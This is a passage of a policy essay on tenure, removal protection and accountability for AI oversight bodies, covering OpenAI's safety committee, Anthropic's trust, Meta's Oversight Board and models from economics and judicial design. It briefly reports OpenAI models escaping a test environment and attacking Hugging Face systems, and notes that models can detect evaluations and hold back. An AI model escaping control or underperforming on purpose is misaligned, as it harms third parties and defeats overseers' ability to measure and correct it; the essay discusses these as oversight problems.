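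Nobody had dismissed the directors, because only they had the power to do so. They could legally have stayed, but might have been left in charge of a company with almost no employees. Life tenure would not have helped them, just as fixed terms did not help the Argentine central bank governors whom everyone expected to resign.

The directors may also have made the wrong decision, or made the right one but explained it badly. A law firm reviewed the events for the new board and reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. In The Economist that May, two of the former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

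### The safety committee OpenAI has now

OpenAI's new board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) named Altman, the chief executive, as one of the four directors leading it, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware had first demanded conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed version:

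- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The safety committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings.
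- A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

These conditions protect the committee's powers much better than its members. The memorandum sets no terms of office for members and no grounds for removing them. OpenAI must notify the Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority, but not before it changes who sits on the committee.

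The committee's members are Foundation directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, seven of the eight Foundation directors after the restructuring, including Altman, were also directors of the company. The exception was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Investors have some leverage over the other seven. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics, says a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can also remove company directors, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. Stockholders can't remove Kolter this way, but the other Foundation directors could presumably replace him.

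In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on AI alignment, to its board and to the committee. He has no vote on the company's board, so the investors cannot remove him either. Christiano is also a senior adviser at CAISI, where he takes no part in model evaluations or anything involving OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

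Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two model delays, that its requests for more data had caused others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. A short delay is also much less drastic than dismissing a chief executive, so the lack of resistance doesn't show how the company would react to a long delay. The testimony weakens an earlier criticism by Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because it had never imposed its values on the business.

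In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. It also found no public sign that the committee, whose members all work part-time, has its own staff. A committee can't halt a test it doesn't know about, and more secure tenure would not ensure that it is told.

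The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company it controls. It received 26 per cent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and it will get more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The committee's members cannot step aside from matters involving OpenAI, as judges must from cases in which they have a financial interest.

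### Removal protection for the safety staff

A board inside a company depends on employees to tell it what the models can do. In 2024 Caputo described how a warning would move through OpenAI. A Preparedness Team tested new models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to refer cases to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and nothing protected anyone from removal. The board therefore relied on information from people the chief executive controlled.

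Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed treating these teams like independent agencies. Their members would be protected from removal, and the board would have to ratify their appointments. The company would also set aside money for their work that did not depend on its continued growth, so that staff could oppose the chief executive without risking their livelihoods. Caputo's models included the Federal Reserve, which funds itself from interest on the securities it holds, and the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court has since taken away the commission's protection from removal, but a company can still give its own teams that protection.

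Caputo admits that safety teams that nobody can easily overrule would slow the company down and use resources that could go into useful products. He also thinks outside regulation would still be necessary. The article doesn't specify what would justify dismissing a protected employee or who would decide, and a company's lawyers would dispute those points first.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubts that unusual corporate structures can restrain the profit motive. Caputo summarises his view that a chief executive will remove any internal team unless some power in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. OpenAI's record supports this view. Almost half of its AI safety researchers left between the change of board and October 2024, by which time the company had largely dismantled their teams. Protection from removal would not have kept people who chose to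 leave, and it would not stop a company from closing a whole team.

Tallarita's condition may not be enough either, because OpenAI's directors had that kind of structural power in 2023 and still lost. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards. A legal requirement would at least stop a company from abolishing the committee after a dispute.

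### The teams due by 31 December 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with the White House on controlling their models. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised to give oversight staff enough power to do their work, but nobody announced a way to enforce this. In December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

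| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Neither account mentions any protection from dismissal for members of the internal teams. The promises on the list are voluntary, and a company could form its team on 31 December and replace it in January without breaking any of them.

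Two days after the September signing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, showing how exposed such staff are. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that was investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article whose writers support AI whistleblowers, objected that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing it.

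Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended themselves in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the safety committee and two other advisory groups. They deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that company policy on the investigation was still taking shape while Korbak worked on it, and that Balesni had been coordinating with directors and executives on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable. Wang, they write, opened an executive's email by accident, through access she had asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes. They also warn that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

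Outsiders can't tell which side is right. Under a for-cause rule with a neutral judge, OpenAI would have had to prove its accusation, and the remaining staff would have learned what conduct justified dismissal. The researchers might still have lost, since mishandling confidential information is an ordinary ground for dismissal.

A 2025 California law, SB 53, already bars the largest AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a superior who can act on it. But it doesn't cover everything an employee might tell a private evaluator such as METR.

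### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic chose a trust, which the company describes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* as having five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold Class T shares, a special class that lets them elect directors. According to Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, the directors they have chosen now form a majority of the board. The trust does not test or block models itself, but it can influence decisions about them indirectly by changing the people who supervise the chief executive.

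The trustees elect their own successors and serve one year at a time. Hamilton's warning about reappointment applies in a milder form, because a trustee has to please the other trustees rather than the company. A majority could still drop an inconvenient colleague at the end of any year without giving a reason.

Turnover has been high. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, it also said that two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had ended their terms. Two other founding trustees had already left, including Christiano, who went to work for the government in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Few people are both expert and independent enough for these posts, and the same names keep coming up.

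Yoshino and Lemos complained in July 2026 that the trust's governing agreement was not public. Outsiders therefore could not check who may remove a trustee before the year is up, or on what grounds.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's designers published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the stockholders can amend it together. The trustees and the directors could do so until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders can also amend it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows over time. The designers called this last route a failsafe for stockholders. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that, because of this route, Anthropic had not shown that the trust could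 do anything the company's stockholders disliked.

Duball reports that by late September 2026 Anthropic had a prospectus for selling its shares to the public. A sale would bring in new stockholders, some of whom might want faster releases than the trust's directors would accept. Whether the new stockholders could use the failsafe against the trustees would depend on how large a majority the agreement requires by then and how many votes the new shares carry.

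Enforcement is also largely internal. The trust exists to serve a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue. According to its designers, the company can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The trustees could presumably sue to defend their right to elect directors, but a member of the public who thought the trustees had neglected their duty probably could not sue.

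### Meta's Oversight Board

Companies have closed or ignored several of their own advisory boards. Google shut down an AI ethics council in 2019 about a week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board.

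The Oversight Board, which reviews what Meta removes from Facebook and Instagram, has lasted much longer. Its charter lets members serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees who administer the Board may remove a member for breaking its code of conduct, but not for a decision about content, which is the most important ground to rule out. Members still have less protection than a judge with life tenure, because their terms end and the trustees control renewal.

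Meta funds the Board through a trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and it cannot take the money back. The trust funds a separate company that contracts with the members, so Meta doesn't pay them directly. But Meta chose the first trustees, and the Board will eventually need more money from Meta or another funder.

Yoshino and Lemos are both members of Meta's Oversight Board. They report that the Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether particular posts should stay up, and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations at least in part. They describe the Board as far from perfect. Its binding power covers individual posts, while Meta keeps control of the rules. Meta could therefore end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its policy on hateful speech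 in January 2025 without removing any Board members. The Board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily.

Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies create a body with irrevocable funding. Its members would serve fixed, staggered terms rather than for life, and the company could remove them only for cause. The body would publish its reasons, and the company would have to respond publicly even to non-binding advice.

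The Board's record is encouraging for small decisions. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring one post, but an AI company that held back a new model for two months could lose a large part of its revenue and its lead over a rival. It would therefore have far more reason than Meta to look for a way out of an agreement to obey such a board.

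## Accountability for technical judgement

A company that has to hold back a model for two months will want to know who is accountable if the board is wrong. If Congress could remove board members only by impeachment, there would be no guarantee that a bad member would lose the seat. The federal courts have the same problem with bad judges, and they deal with it by correcting the judges' decisions rather than removing the judges.

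### How judges answer for their rulings

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Under this definition, an official is accountable if outsiders can see what the official does, the official has to justify it to a competent body, and that body can impose consequences.

A trial judge normally decides after two opposing sides have argued, and explains important decisions in writing. The losing side can point to any argument the judge ignored, and a panel of appeal judges can reverse the ruling. Judges must also follow precedent, the earlier decisions of higher courts, so lawyers can notice when a judge treats similar cases differently. Reversal mostly affects the ruling, since even a judge who is often reversed keeps the post and the salary.

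These checks are weakest for the Supreme Court because no other court reviews its decisions, although Congress can rewrite a statute that the justices have misread. A single national AI oversight board would be in a similar position unless its founders created a body to hear appeals.

| Check on a judge | Could an AI oversight board have it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Yes | Some details would help attackers or expose trade secrets |
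| Opposing arguments | Partly | The company argues for release, and nobody has the job of arguing against it |
| Appeal | Partly | Few outsiders could repeat the tests |
| Precedent | Only weakly | Models and tests change within months |

A statute could fix the second problem by paying an advocate to argue the public's case, as Barkow's proposals suggest. The board could address the last problem by publishing its test methods and committing to them until it announced a change. A company could then at least show when the board had departed from its own rules.

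### What a court could correct

Suppose a board reports that a model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks and concludes that criminals will use it for serious attacks within a year. Another laboratory could repeat the measurement, but nobody can check the forecast on the day the board blocks the release.

Even measurements of a model's abilities are less reliable than they look. Rost points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, that the testers failed to draw it out, or that the model held back. Researchers have not agreed on how much testing is enough to tell which explanation is correct.

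American judges have argued for decades about how closely to check agencies' technical judgements. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a 1976 case about lead in petrol, Judge David Bazelon called it "dangerously unreliable" for technically illiterate judges to review scientific evidence, and wanted courts to focus on whether the agency had followed a fair procedure. Judge Harold Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough of the science to see whether the agency had reasoned sensibly. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that a court must generally be at its most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

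An AI company that appealed would therefore have a fair chance of winning if the board had ignored its evidence, but a poor one if the board had merely drawn the wrong conclusion. That would protect the board against harassing lawsuits but leave its worst technical mistakes in place.

The Food and Drug Administration shows that technical regulators can do better. Rost compared six existing arrangements for governing AI and rated the agency's handling of medical devices that use AI "strong" on accountability. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public meetings of outside advisers, collects reports of harm and can recall a product. It had authorised at least 1,250 of these devices by early 2025, but most were narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost admits that the six cases cannot separate the effect of more capable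 AI from the effect of weaker institutions.

The companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), argues that every form of oversight assumes overseers can evaluate what they oversee. When they can't, checks that used to work separately begin to fail together. The paper concerns a hypothetical superintelligent system with power over people, but those overseeing an AI oversight board could face a mild version of the problem. If Congress, the courts and the press all depended on the board's own account of its tests, having all three watch the board would be little better than having one.

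### When secure officials decide better

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) is the best-known attempt by economists to work out when the public gains from officials it cannot remove. In its model, someone must make two decisions, one after the other, each with a right and a wrong option. Voters can decide for themselves, leave the decisions to a "politician" who faces re-election between the two, or leave them to a "judge" who stays in office regardless.

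Voters know only that the popular option is right with probability p, which is at least one half. The official knows which option is right, but shares the voters' interests only with probability s, and otherwise prefers the wrong option. If each right decision is worth one point, the expected totals are:

- voters decide: 2p
- judge: 2s
- politician who cares more about keeping the job than about the decision: p + s
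- politician who cares more about the decision: s × [1 + s + 2p(1 − s)]

The job-loving politician picks the popular option first, wins re-election and then does as he likes. His total is the average of the voters' and the judge's, so it can never beat both. On a technical question the public might have p = 0.55, and a decent selection process might give s = 0.7. Voters then score 1.10, the judge 1.40, the job-loving politician 1.25 and the other politician 1.42. The other politician beats the judge by only 0.02 because voters can evaluate an official only by whether the choice was popular. If p falls to 0.5, that advantage disappears.

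Maskin and Tirole then suppose that the official has to work to find the right answer. G is the value of making the preferred decision, and k is the value of keeping the job divided by G. A judge will study the question if the effort required is less than (1 − p) × G. A politician who shares the voters' interests will study it only if the effort is less than (1 − p) × G × (1 − k). With p = 0.6, G = 10 and k = 0.5, the judge will put in up to 4 units of effort and the politician only up to 2. A person who could lose the job for acting on bad news has less reason to look for it, which is a strong argument for protecting people who test AI models.

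The result changes if voters learn quickly whether the first decision was right. Let q be the chance that they find out before the election. If k × q is greater than 1, even a politician with the wrong preferences can do best by choosing correctly the first time. The total is then 1 + s, or 1.70 in the example, compared with 1.40 for the judge.

Maskin and Tirole conclude that unaccountable officials do best when the public knows little, information is hard to get and feedback is slow, all of which is true of AI testing. But they also conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions. On a momentous question even a politician cares more about the outcome than about keeping the job, and so panders less, and voters can still remove anyone whose choice looks suspicious. They would also give unaccountable officials less discretion than elected ones. A board with life tenure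 and broad power to stop any release would fit this advice badly.

The model also leaves out officials who study hard, mean well and still get the answer wrong, which is what critics of an AI oversight board would worry about most. Its officials go wrong only because they have bad motives or don't bother to study. They also answer to voters, whereas members of a federal board would mostly fear a President. This difference probably strengthens the case for secure tenure, since a President's wishes are easier to discover than the public's and may reflect a donor's interests.

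Maskin and Tirole's short passage on monitoring bodies fits an AI board better. These are offices, like the Comptroller General's, that assess other officials' work without making decisions themselves, and they make the public more likely to learn the truth. Maskin and Tirole tentatively suggest that monitors should have secure posts, because a monitor who feared the voters would pander just as officials do. But better information helps only if the people under review can lose their posts. On this reasoning, the people who test models should be hard to remove, and those who decide on releases should be easier to remove.

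### A reputation among experts

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, the first part of which appeared in 2007, Alesina and Tabellini assume that even secure officials have to impress the professional peers and future employers who judge their ability. Outsiders see only a policy's result, which is the sum of talent, effort and luck. A politician needs a result just good enough to win re-election, while a bureaucrat gains from every improvement because each one raises observers' estimate of the bureaucrat's talent.

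Let V measure how much talent varies between candidates and N how much luck affects results. If both jobs offer rewards of equal value, each official works until the cost of a little more effort equals:

- bureaucrat: V / (V + N)
- politician: 1 / √(2π(V + N))

With V and N both equal to 1, the bureaucrat's figure is 0.50 and the politician's is 0.28. If V rises to 4, the bureaucrat's figure rises to 0.80 and the politician's falls to 0.18. Alesina and Tabellini therefore favour bureaucrats for difficult technical work, where it is hard to know in advance who is good at it.

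If luck matters more, so that N rises to 9 while V stays at 1, the politician's figure falls to 0.13 and the other official's to 0.10. Both then make little effort, though the politician makes slightly more. An AI oversight board's results would be very noisy, because a safe model and a dangerous one that nobody has yet misused look the same from outside. Alesina and Tabellini argue that expert peers can judge technical work better than voters can, which reduces the noise.

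That answer depends on who the peers are. Many of an AI expert's peers work for AI companies, which are also the expert's likely future employers. A board member who wants to seem brilliant to those companies may avoid findings they consider naive. Lockwood and Makris (2013), in *Pandering to the Market?*, reworked the comparison for officials who have the same career options whether they are elected or appointed. In the simplest case, election is always better. Appointment can be better when voters and the job market have different information or want different skills. Voters and AI companies differ in both ways, but that alone doesn't make the companies' opinion a good guide.

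Life tenure weakens board members' incentive to appear competent. Alesina and Tabellini note that job security may leave lower-ranking officials with little reason to look competent. Members who never need another job are motivated only by pride and concern for their reputation, although these motives can be strong. Alesina and Tabellini give the example of Alan Greenspan, who surely still cared about his reputation after leaving the Federal Reserve.

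The board would need a goal set in advance. In Britain, politicians choose an inflation target and the Bank of England picks the interest rate to reach it. Congress could similarly decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the board to measure it. But unlike inflation, the risk from a new AI model has no official index.

### Secret votes and public ones

Renewable terms are the usual way to hold judges on international courts to account. Lawyers who study those courts describe a "judicial trilemma", in which a court can fully have at most two of these three: independence, accountability through reappointment, and transparency about how each judge voted. If governments can see a judge's votes and also decide on reappointment, the judge has a reason to please them.

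The Court of Justice of the European Union gives up transparency by issuing a single judgment without dissents or a vote count. Its judges serve renewable six-year terms, but a government can't tell how its own judge voted. Members of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body also served short renewable terms, and their dissents were anonymous, but each report named the three members who had heard the case. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member because it objected to some of the reports in cases he had heard.

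The US Supreme Court gives up reappointment and keeps independence and transparency. An AI oversight board with life tenure could do the same. It could publish every member's vote and forecast, and a President couldn't use that record to decide whom to reappoint. That is a real advantage, because outsiders can't assess a member whose judgements are secret. However, the trilemma between reappointment, independence and transparency leaves out some pressures. Even with a post for life, a member who hopes for a job at an AI company could use public votes to impress it. The trilemma also treats accountability only as reappointment, but judges who never face reappointment still have to give reasons and accept reversal.

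### Inefficiency, the ground that impeachment lacks

Incompetence hardly counts as a high crime, but the laws behind most independent commissions allow removal for it by listing inefficiency alongside neglect of duty and malfeasance. *The Three Permissions* (Manners and Menand, 2021) traces the history of these terms. Neglect and malfeasance were old common-law terms for failing to do one's duty and for doing it wrongfully. Inefficiency came into use in the nineteenth century to describe waste by inept officials who owed their posts to political connections. Indiana was the first state to combine the three grounds, in 1843, after its railway and canal projects had defaulted. Congress copied the phrase in 1887 for the Interstate Commerce Commission because it wanted a readily available alternative to impeachment, especially for the months when it was not sitting.

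On this account, an inefficient official lacks the skill to do the job, or does it so inexpertly or wastefully that the public suffers. Ignoring the President's policy would not be a ground for removal. Sunstein and Vermeule (2021), in *Presidential Review*, read the same words as letting the President review what an agency does and dismiss its heads when they break the law. The Supreme Court has never defined the phrase. Since *Slaughter* the dispute matters less for federal regulators, but a state, a company or the founders of a federal body that only takes measurements could still use the word "inefficiency" in their removal rules.

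The ground has hardly ever led to a dismissal after a proper hearing. As of 2018, the only example was a case that Bamzai (2018) found in the papers of President Taft and Felix Frankfurter and described in *Taft, Frankfurter, and the First Presidential For-Cause Removal*. It involved the Board of General Appraisers, whose members decided how customs law applied to imported goods when duties supplied at least half of federal income. In late 1912, Taft appointed a committee of inquiry that included the young Frankfurter, later a Supreme Court justice. The committee held that self-dealing and "incompetence" fell within the three statutory grounds. Taft dismissed board members Thaddeus Sharretts and Roy Chamberlain on his last day in office, in March 1913.

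The process took less than six months, and the accused received notice and a hearing. But because the case involved self-dealing, it is weak evidence that a President could remove an honest official for being bad at technical work.

An AI oversight board faces the opposite danger, because while the science of testing is unsettled, a hostile President can always find an expert who would have tested a model differently and call the difference inefficiency. Trump did much the same to McEntarfer when he presented ordinary revisions to the job figures as proof of rigging. The law once offered some defence. Legal History Blog's *Manners and Menand on the Removal Power* (2026) describes a newer article, which finds that nearly all courts used to treat removal for cause as a decision that, like a judge's, had to be based on evidence. The exchange of letters that the Supreme Court accepted in *Cook*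 is a much weaker safeguard.

A statute could define the ground for removal more narrowly, as a pattern of serious departures from the board's published methods, and leave the finding to a panel of outside specialists not chosen by the President. A single wrong forecast should never be enough, but it is much harder to say how many would be.

### Eighty-three judgements

Suppose each member makes a yes-or-no judgement on whether a model is safe enough to release, and that events later show who was right. A good member is right 90 per cent of the time and a weak one 80 per cent. An examiner wants proof that a member belongs to the first group. The examiner accepts a 5 per cent chance of passing a weak member by luck, and wants an 80 per cent chance of recognising a good one. The standard formula for the number of judgements needed is:

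n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 83

The normal-curve values for the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent are 1.645 and 0.842. A member would need to get at least 73 of the 83 right to pass. At twelve models a year, the test would take about seven years, and one good member in five would still fail.

A fair removal procedure would start from the opposite presumption, that the member is good until the record proves otherwise. With the same error rates, it would need 69 judgements, or almost six years, and would miss one weak member in five. Cutting both kinds of error to 5 per cent would take 133 judgements, or eleven years.

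In practice the wait would be longer, because nobody can observe the outcome of a release that the board blocked. A company may later release a revised version, but that is a different model. If the board blocks three of its twelve models each year, only nine judgements a year can count, and reaching 83 takes more than nine years. The judgements left out are the ones companies complain about most. Outcomes are uncertain even for approved models, since harm becomes visible only if somebody misuses the model and an investigator traces the damage back to it.

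The percentage of decisions a member gets right can also mislead. If nine models in ten are safe, a member who approves everything without reading the reports is right 90 per cent of the time. But one dangerous approval might do more damage than all the other decisions could prevent.

Smaller predictions that can be checked sooner would help. Members could forecast whether outside researchers will get round a model's safeguards within ninety days, or what score a second laboratory will get when it repeats a test. Ten such forecasts on each of twelve models would give the board 120 outcomes a year. Forecasts about the same model tend to go wrong together, so these would provide less evidence than 120 independent ones. They would also test a member's understanding of current systems more than their judgement of rare disasters. Still, they would give the public some record within a single presidential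 term, and that record could include blocked models if a second laboratory had access to them.

### Expertise that goes out of date

Another problem with a slow examination is that the person may change before it ends. Suppose somebody had joined an AI oversight board in 2000 and served for 26 years, the recent average for a Supreme Court justice. That member would have taken office seventeen years before researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and life tenure would have protected the member's seat throughout.

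The best evidence on how experts' performance changes over a career comes from medicine. In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors' performance. Doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure in 32 of the evaluations and better on every measure in only one. Most of the evaluations measured doctors' knowledge or whether they followed current guidelines, which favours people who trained recently.

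A 2017 study by Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues compared death rates by doctors' age across more than 700,000 hospital admissions of older Americans, whom hospitals largely assigned to whichever doctor was on duty. After adjustment for differences between the patients, 10.8 per cent of those treated by doctors under 40 died within thirty days, compared with 12.1 per cent for doctors aged 60 or over. Among doctors who treated many patients, age made no clear difference.

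The last result suggests that practice matters more than age. Members of an AI oversight board who kept running tests or reading them closely might stay competent for a long time. Those who spent their days in hearings and meetings probably would not, and AI changes faster than hospital medicine. The comparison is also loose because members would rely on younger staff for the technical work. The members would weigh evidence and spot weak arguments, and those skills last longer than knowledge of any particular system. But members who could no longer follow their staff's work could not correct its mistakes.

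Honest decline can take years to establish even in law, where knowledge dates slowly, as the dispute over Judge Newman shows.

### Independence without consequences

Dan Katz and Stephen Miran make a general case against protecting experts from their own mistakes in *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes* (2024), published the year before Miran joined the Federal Reserve's board. They blame the Federal Reserve for the worst inflation in four decades, saying it kept money too loose after the pandemic, dismissed rising prices as "transitory", and went on buying mortgage bonds into 2022, when house prices had already risen 20 per cent in a year. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the head of the regional reserve bank that had supervised it kept her post.

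Two senior officials resigned in 2021 over their personal trading, but no official resigned or lost a post over policy. Katz and Miran ask why the system removes people for minor ethical lapses and keeps those whose errors harm the whole country. They also complain that neither the bank nor the President appointed or promoted anyone after 2021 with a record of predicting the inflation. They attribute this to independence, which they say protects a shared way of thinking because nobody inside is penalized for being wrong.

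The argument applies more strongly to judges' tenure than to that of Federal Reserve governors, whom the President can remove for cause. An AI board member removable only by impeachment might approve a disastrous model, learn nothing from it and still vote on the next one.

Katz and Miran would let the President dismiss the Federal Reserve's governors at will, but they don't want the President to control interest rates, and they warn that too much political control produces bad policy. They would bar governors from working for the executive branch for four years after leaving. State governors would choose the boards of the twelve regional reserve banks, and the heads of all twelve banks would vote on rates, outnumbering the President's seven appointees. The President could also dismiss those twelve heads, but could not pick their successors.

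Their diagnosis of the inflation is open to challenge. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank, with different rules on tenure, made much the same mistake at the same time, and so did many private forecasters who could lose their jobs. This suggests that the difficulty of forecasting explains the mistake at least as much as a lack of consequences does.

Katz and Miran's remedy, dismissal at will, is less convincing than their diagnosis. Huq pointed out that presidents see results more easily than the care behind them. Dismissal at will therefore punishes disagreement more reliably than error. Turkey's President dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, the last of them two days after a large rise in interest rates, and inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022. Drechsel's estimates for the Nixon years also link political pressure on the central bank to higher inflation.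 Katz and Miran could correctly reply that Turkey had nothing like the twelve regional votes in their proposal, but an AI oversight board of five or seven members would also lack that counterweight.

Board members can face consequences for errors without being dismissed. The board could have a second laboratory repeat a sample of its tests each year and publish every result that could not be reproduced, with the names of the members who had relied on it. It could also bar members with poor records from leading reviews, provided that people outside the board kept those records. A President could not use either measure to get a more agreeable board, and members with life tenure would still have a reason to avoid being wrong.

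## Designs between life tenure and service at will

Many institutions protect their officials without appointing them for life. European institutions have used two alternatives, a single long term and removal by a court. Since *Slaughter*, some American proposals have turned to limiting what a regulator can do, no matter who holds the job.

### One long term, with no second

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Each state has one judge, who also sits in cases against that state. Until 2010, judges served for six years and could seek re-election only if their own government nominated them again, so a judge who ruled against that government risked losing the job.

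The Council of Europe's *Protocol No. 14 to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (2004) limits judges to one nine-year term. A judge can be removed early only if two-thirds of the other judges decide that the judge no longer meets the conditions for the post. The Council of Europe explained that the single term was meant to strengthen the judges' independence and impartiality.

The change took effect in June 2010 and applied to the judges already on the Court. Those in their first term got nine years in all, and the others got two extra years. Because the same judges stayed on but could no longer be re-elected, researchers could separate the effect of the rule from the effect of governments choosing different judges.

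After a treaty ended reappointment, judges became significantly less inclined to vote in favour of the states that had nominated them. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, studied the separate opinions that judges write when they disagree with a judgment or want to add to it. Judges wrote more of these opinions after the change, and more of them criticised the judge's own state while fewer defended it. The same treaty let one judge, instead of three, reject hopeless complaints, so judges may have had more time to write. That could explain the larger number of opinions, but hardly the shift from defence to criticism. The rule on dismissal did not change, so the end of reappointment is the most likely cause.

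Secret votes don't fully protect judges with renewable terms from political pressure. *Shaping the Bench* shows that reappointment to the Court of Justice of the European Union depends on a judge's ideology and impact, so governments evidently learn enough about their judges to decide on that basis without seeing their votes.

Members limited to a single term may still need another job afterward. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Reinforcement of the independence of the European Court of Human Rights* (2014) warned that states might still have leverage over judges who would leave before retirement age, since some former judges had struggled to find suitable work. The Assembly wanted governments to help former judges find jobs, but this would leave judges dependent on those governments' goodwill.

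Members who leave an AI oversight board would probably find work at AI companies. The board could pay them for three years after they leave and bar them from the industry during that time. For seven members on a federal trial judge's salary, this would add about $600,000 a year to the board's costs. Another option is to appoint people near the end of their careers, though their technical knowledge might be less current.

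Nine-year terms may be too short for a board if the President chooses all its members. At the European Court of Human Rights, where judges serve nine years, each government nominates candidates for only one of 46 seats. With staggered nine-year terms on a seven-seat board, a two-term President would fill about six seats. Limiting that President to half the seats would take sixteen-year terms, which would keep members in office longer as their knowledge became outdated. But since it takes seven years or more to tell from results whether a member is good or weak, a fixed end date removes weak members without anyone having to prove they are weak, though it removes good members too.

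The Strasbourg rule on dismissal would need changing for a small board. Dismissing a judge takes the votes of two-thirds of the other judges, which is 30 of 45, but on a board of seven it would take only four of the other six members. Four allies could therefore remove the other three members one after another. Requiring five votes would prevent this.

### Removal by a court

The European Central Bank sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. The six members of its executive board each serve a single eight-year term. Only the Court of Justice can force a member to retire early, and only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job. The request must come from the executive board or the bank's governing council, so no government can start the process.

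The governors of national central banks have weaker protection. Their own country can remove them on the same two grounds, but the governor or the ECB's governing council can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice within two months.

Latvia provided the first test in February 2018, when its anti-corruption office barred the central bank's governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties while investigating him for bribery. He and the ECB challenged the ban, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that even a temporary ban counts as removal (*The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank*, 2019). The ruling closed a loophole that would have let a government suspend a governor until the term ran out.

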